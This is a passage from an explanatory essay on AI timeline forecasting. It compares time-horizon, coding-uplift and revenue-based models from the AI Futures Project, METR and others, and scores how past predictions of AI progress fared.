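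The stated reasons did not include a change in d. The curve was still based on the assumption that each doubling would be easier than the last, but the dates moved because growth was faster and the target was lower. Lowering the target from three years to one saves about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months if each doubling takes four months.

Greenblatt's forecasts moved in the same direction in the spring. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but they turned out to be about twenty times as long.

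By August, the AI Futures Project wanted a method that depended less on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one did. They turned to coding uplift, and to a lesser extent to the revenue of AI companies. Their simplest uplift model has three inputs, shown here with Kokotajlo's median values:

1. AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast today.
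2. The gain over working without AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles every five months.
3. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. If an Automated Coder needed an uplift of 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, the date would be only about four months later. Choosing a target is much harder for a forecaster using time horizons, because the plausible targets run from weeks to more than a century.

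Present uplift is harder to estimate. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the date would be May 2029. These dates are 20 months apart, a much smaller gap than different values of d produce.

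The forecasters also expected uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but the simple model does not require this. When they combined uplift, revenue and time horizons in the full model, the three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three. Their overall medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

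### The November forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts more than any measurement of time horizons had. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's figures that AI was now speeding up progress by that much.

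They responded by forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

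The new forecast drew on several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
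| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods do not use time horizons, so they do not depend on d. They project how much AI contributes to research. The first three do not assume that automation speeds up progress any further, so their projections may be too low. But staff reports probably overstate uplift.

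The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the most caution. Fewer than one run in 25 matched what had happened, even with Kokotajlo's settings, so the forecast relies on runs that the model's authors had thought very unlikely. Such runs can match the present for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. They looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

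The forecast also depends heavily on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument implies a lower share, which would make the speed-up due to AI about 1.4 times instead of 1.7. That would still have greatly surprised most forecasters, but it would give less reason to expect such rapid progress in 2027.

### What each forecast rests on

| Forecast | Inherent superexponential growth | AI research labour |
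|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025: superhuman coder in 2027 | 40–45% weight, with d fixed at 0.9 | Large effect, partly from an error |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025: Automated Coder in mid-2032 (Lifland) | Very important; without it, Kokotajlo's date moves back five years | Smaller effect until coding is automated |
| METR, February 2026: over 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 | Not used | Main source of acceleration |
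| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026: Automated Coder in mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Still used, but did not cause the change in dates | Included |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: Automated Coder between late 2027 and early 2030 | Important in one of three methods | Included, and uplift is the preferred measure |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Little or no role in most methods | Main basis |

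The forecasters still think that long tasks become relatively easier, and Lifland repeated his 90% estimate on AXRP in August. But this idea now has much less influence on their dates, because they have found measures that don't require them to guess d and because AI has sped up research sooner than they expected. An early date in these newer forecasts is therefore no evidence that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially without much more AI research labour.

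### How past forecasts scored

The overall pace of events since *AI 2027* is a poor test of its model, because the forecast was too fast on some measures and too slow on others, and none of these measures isolates the effect of d. Early in 2026, its authors estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that uplift was only 17% of the authors' prediction. One of the authors replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had since moved ahead of the scenario. By November, the authors thought that AI's effect on research was ahead of it too.

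Cotra's January 2026 forecast tests pace more directly. Her median for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, which implied a doubling about every five and a half months from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, slower than the recent trend. The forecast was close to METR's November figure, but the change of tasks makes this only a weak success. She had also found that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

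Broader comparisons suggest that most people have underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

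These misses are a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but they provide little evidence of whether growth is faster than exponential. A forecast of one doubling every seven months would have been too low if horizons doubled steadily every four months, and also if each doubling took less time than the last. Correcting the forecast would require a shorter constant doubling time in the first case and a doubling time that keeps shrinking in the second.

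Many forecasters still expect the largest changes much later than the AI Futures Project does. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Lifland and colleagues give a similar milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028. The panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and its members may have changed their minds since. Their dates would fit slow exponential growth in time horizons, but also rapid growth followed by a long wait for AI to master work that time-horizon tests don't cover.
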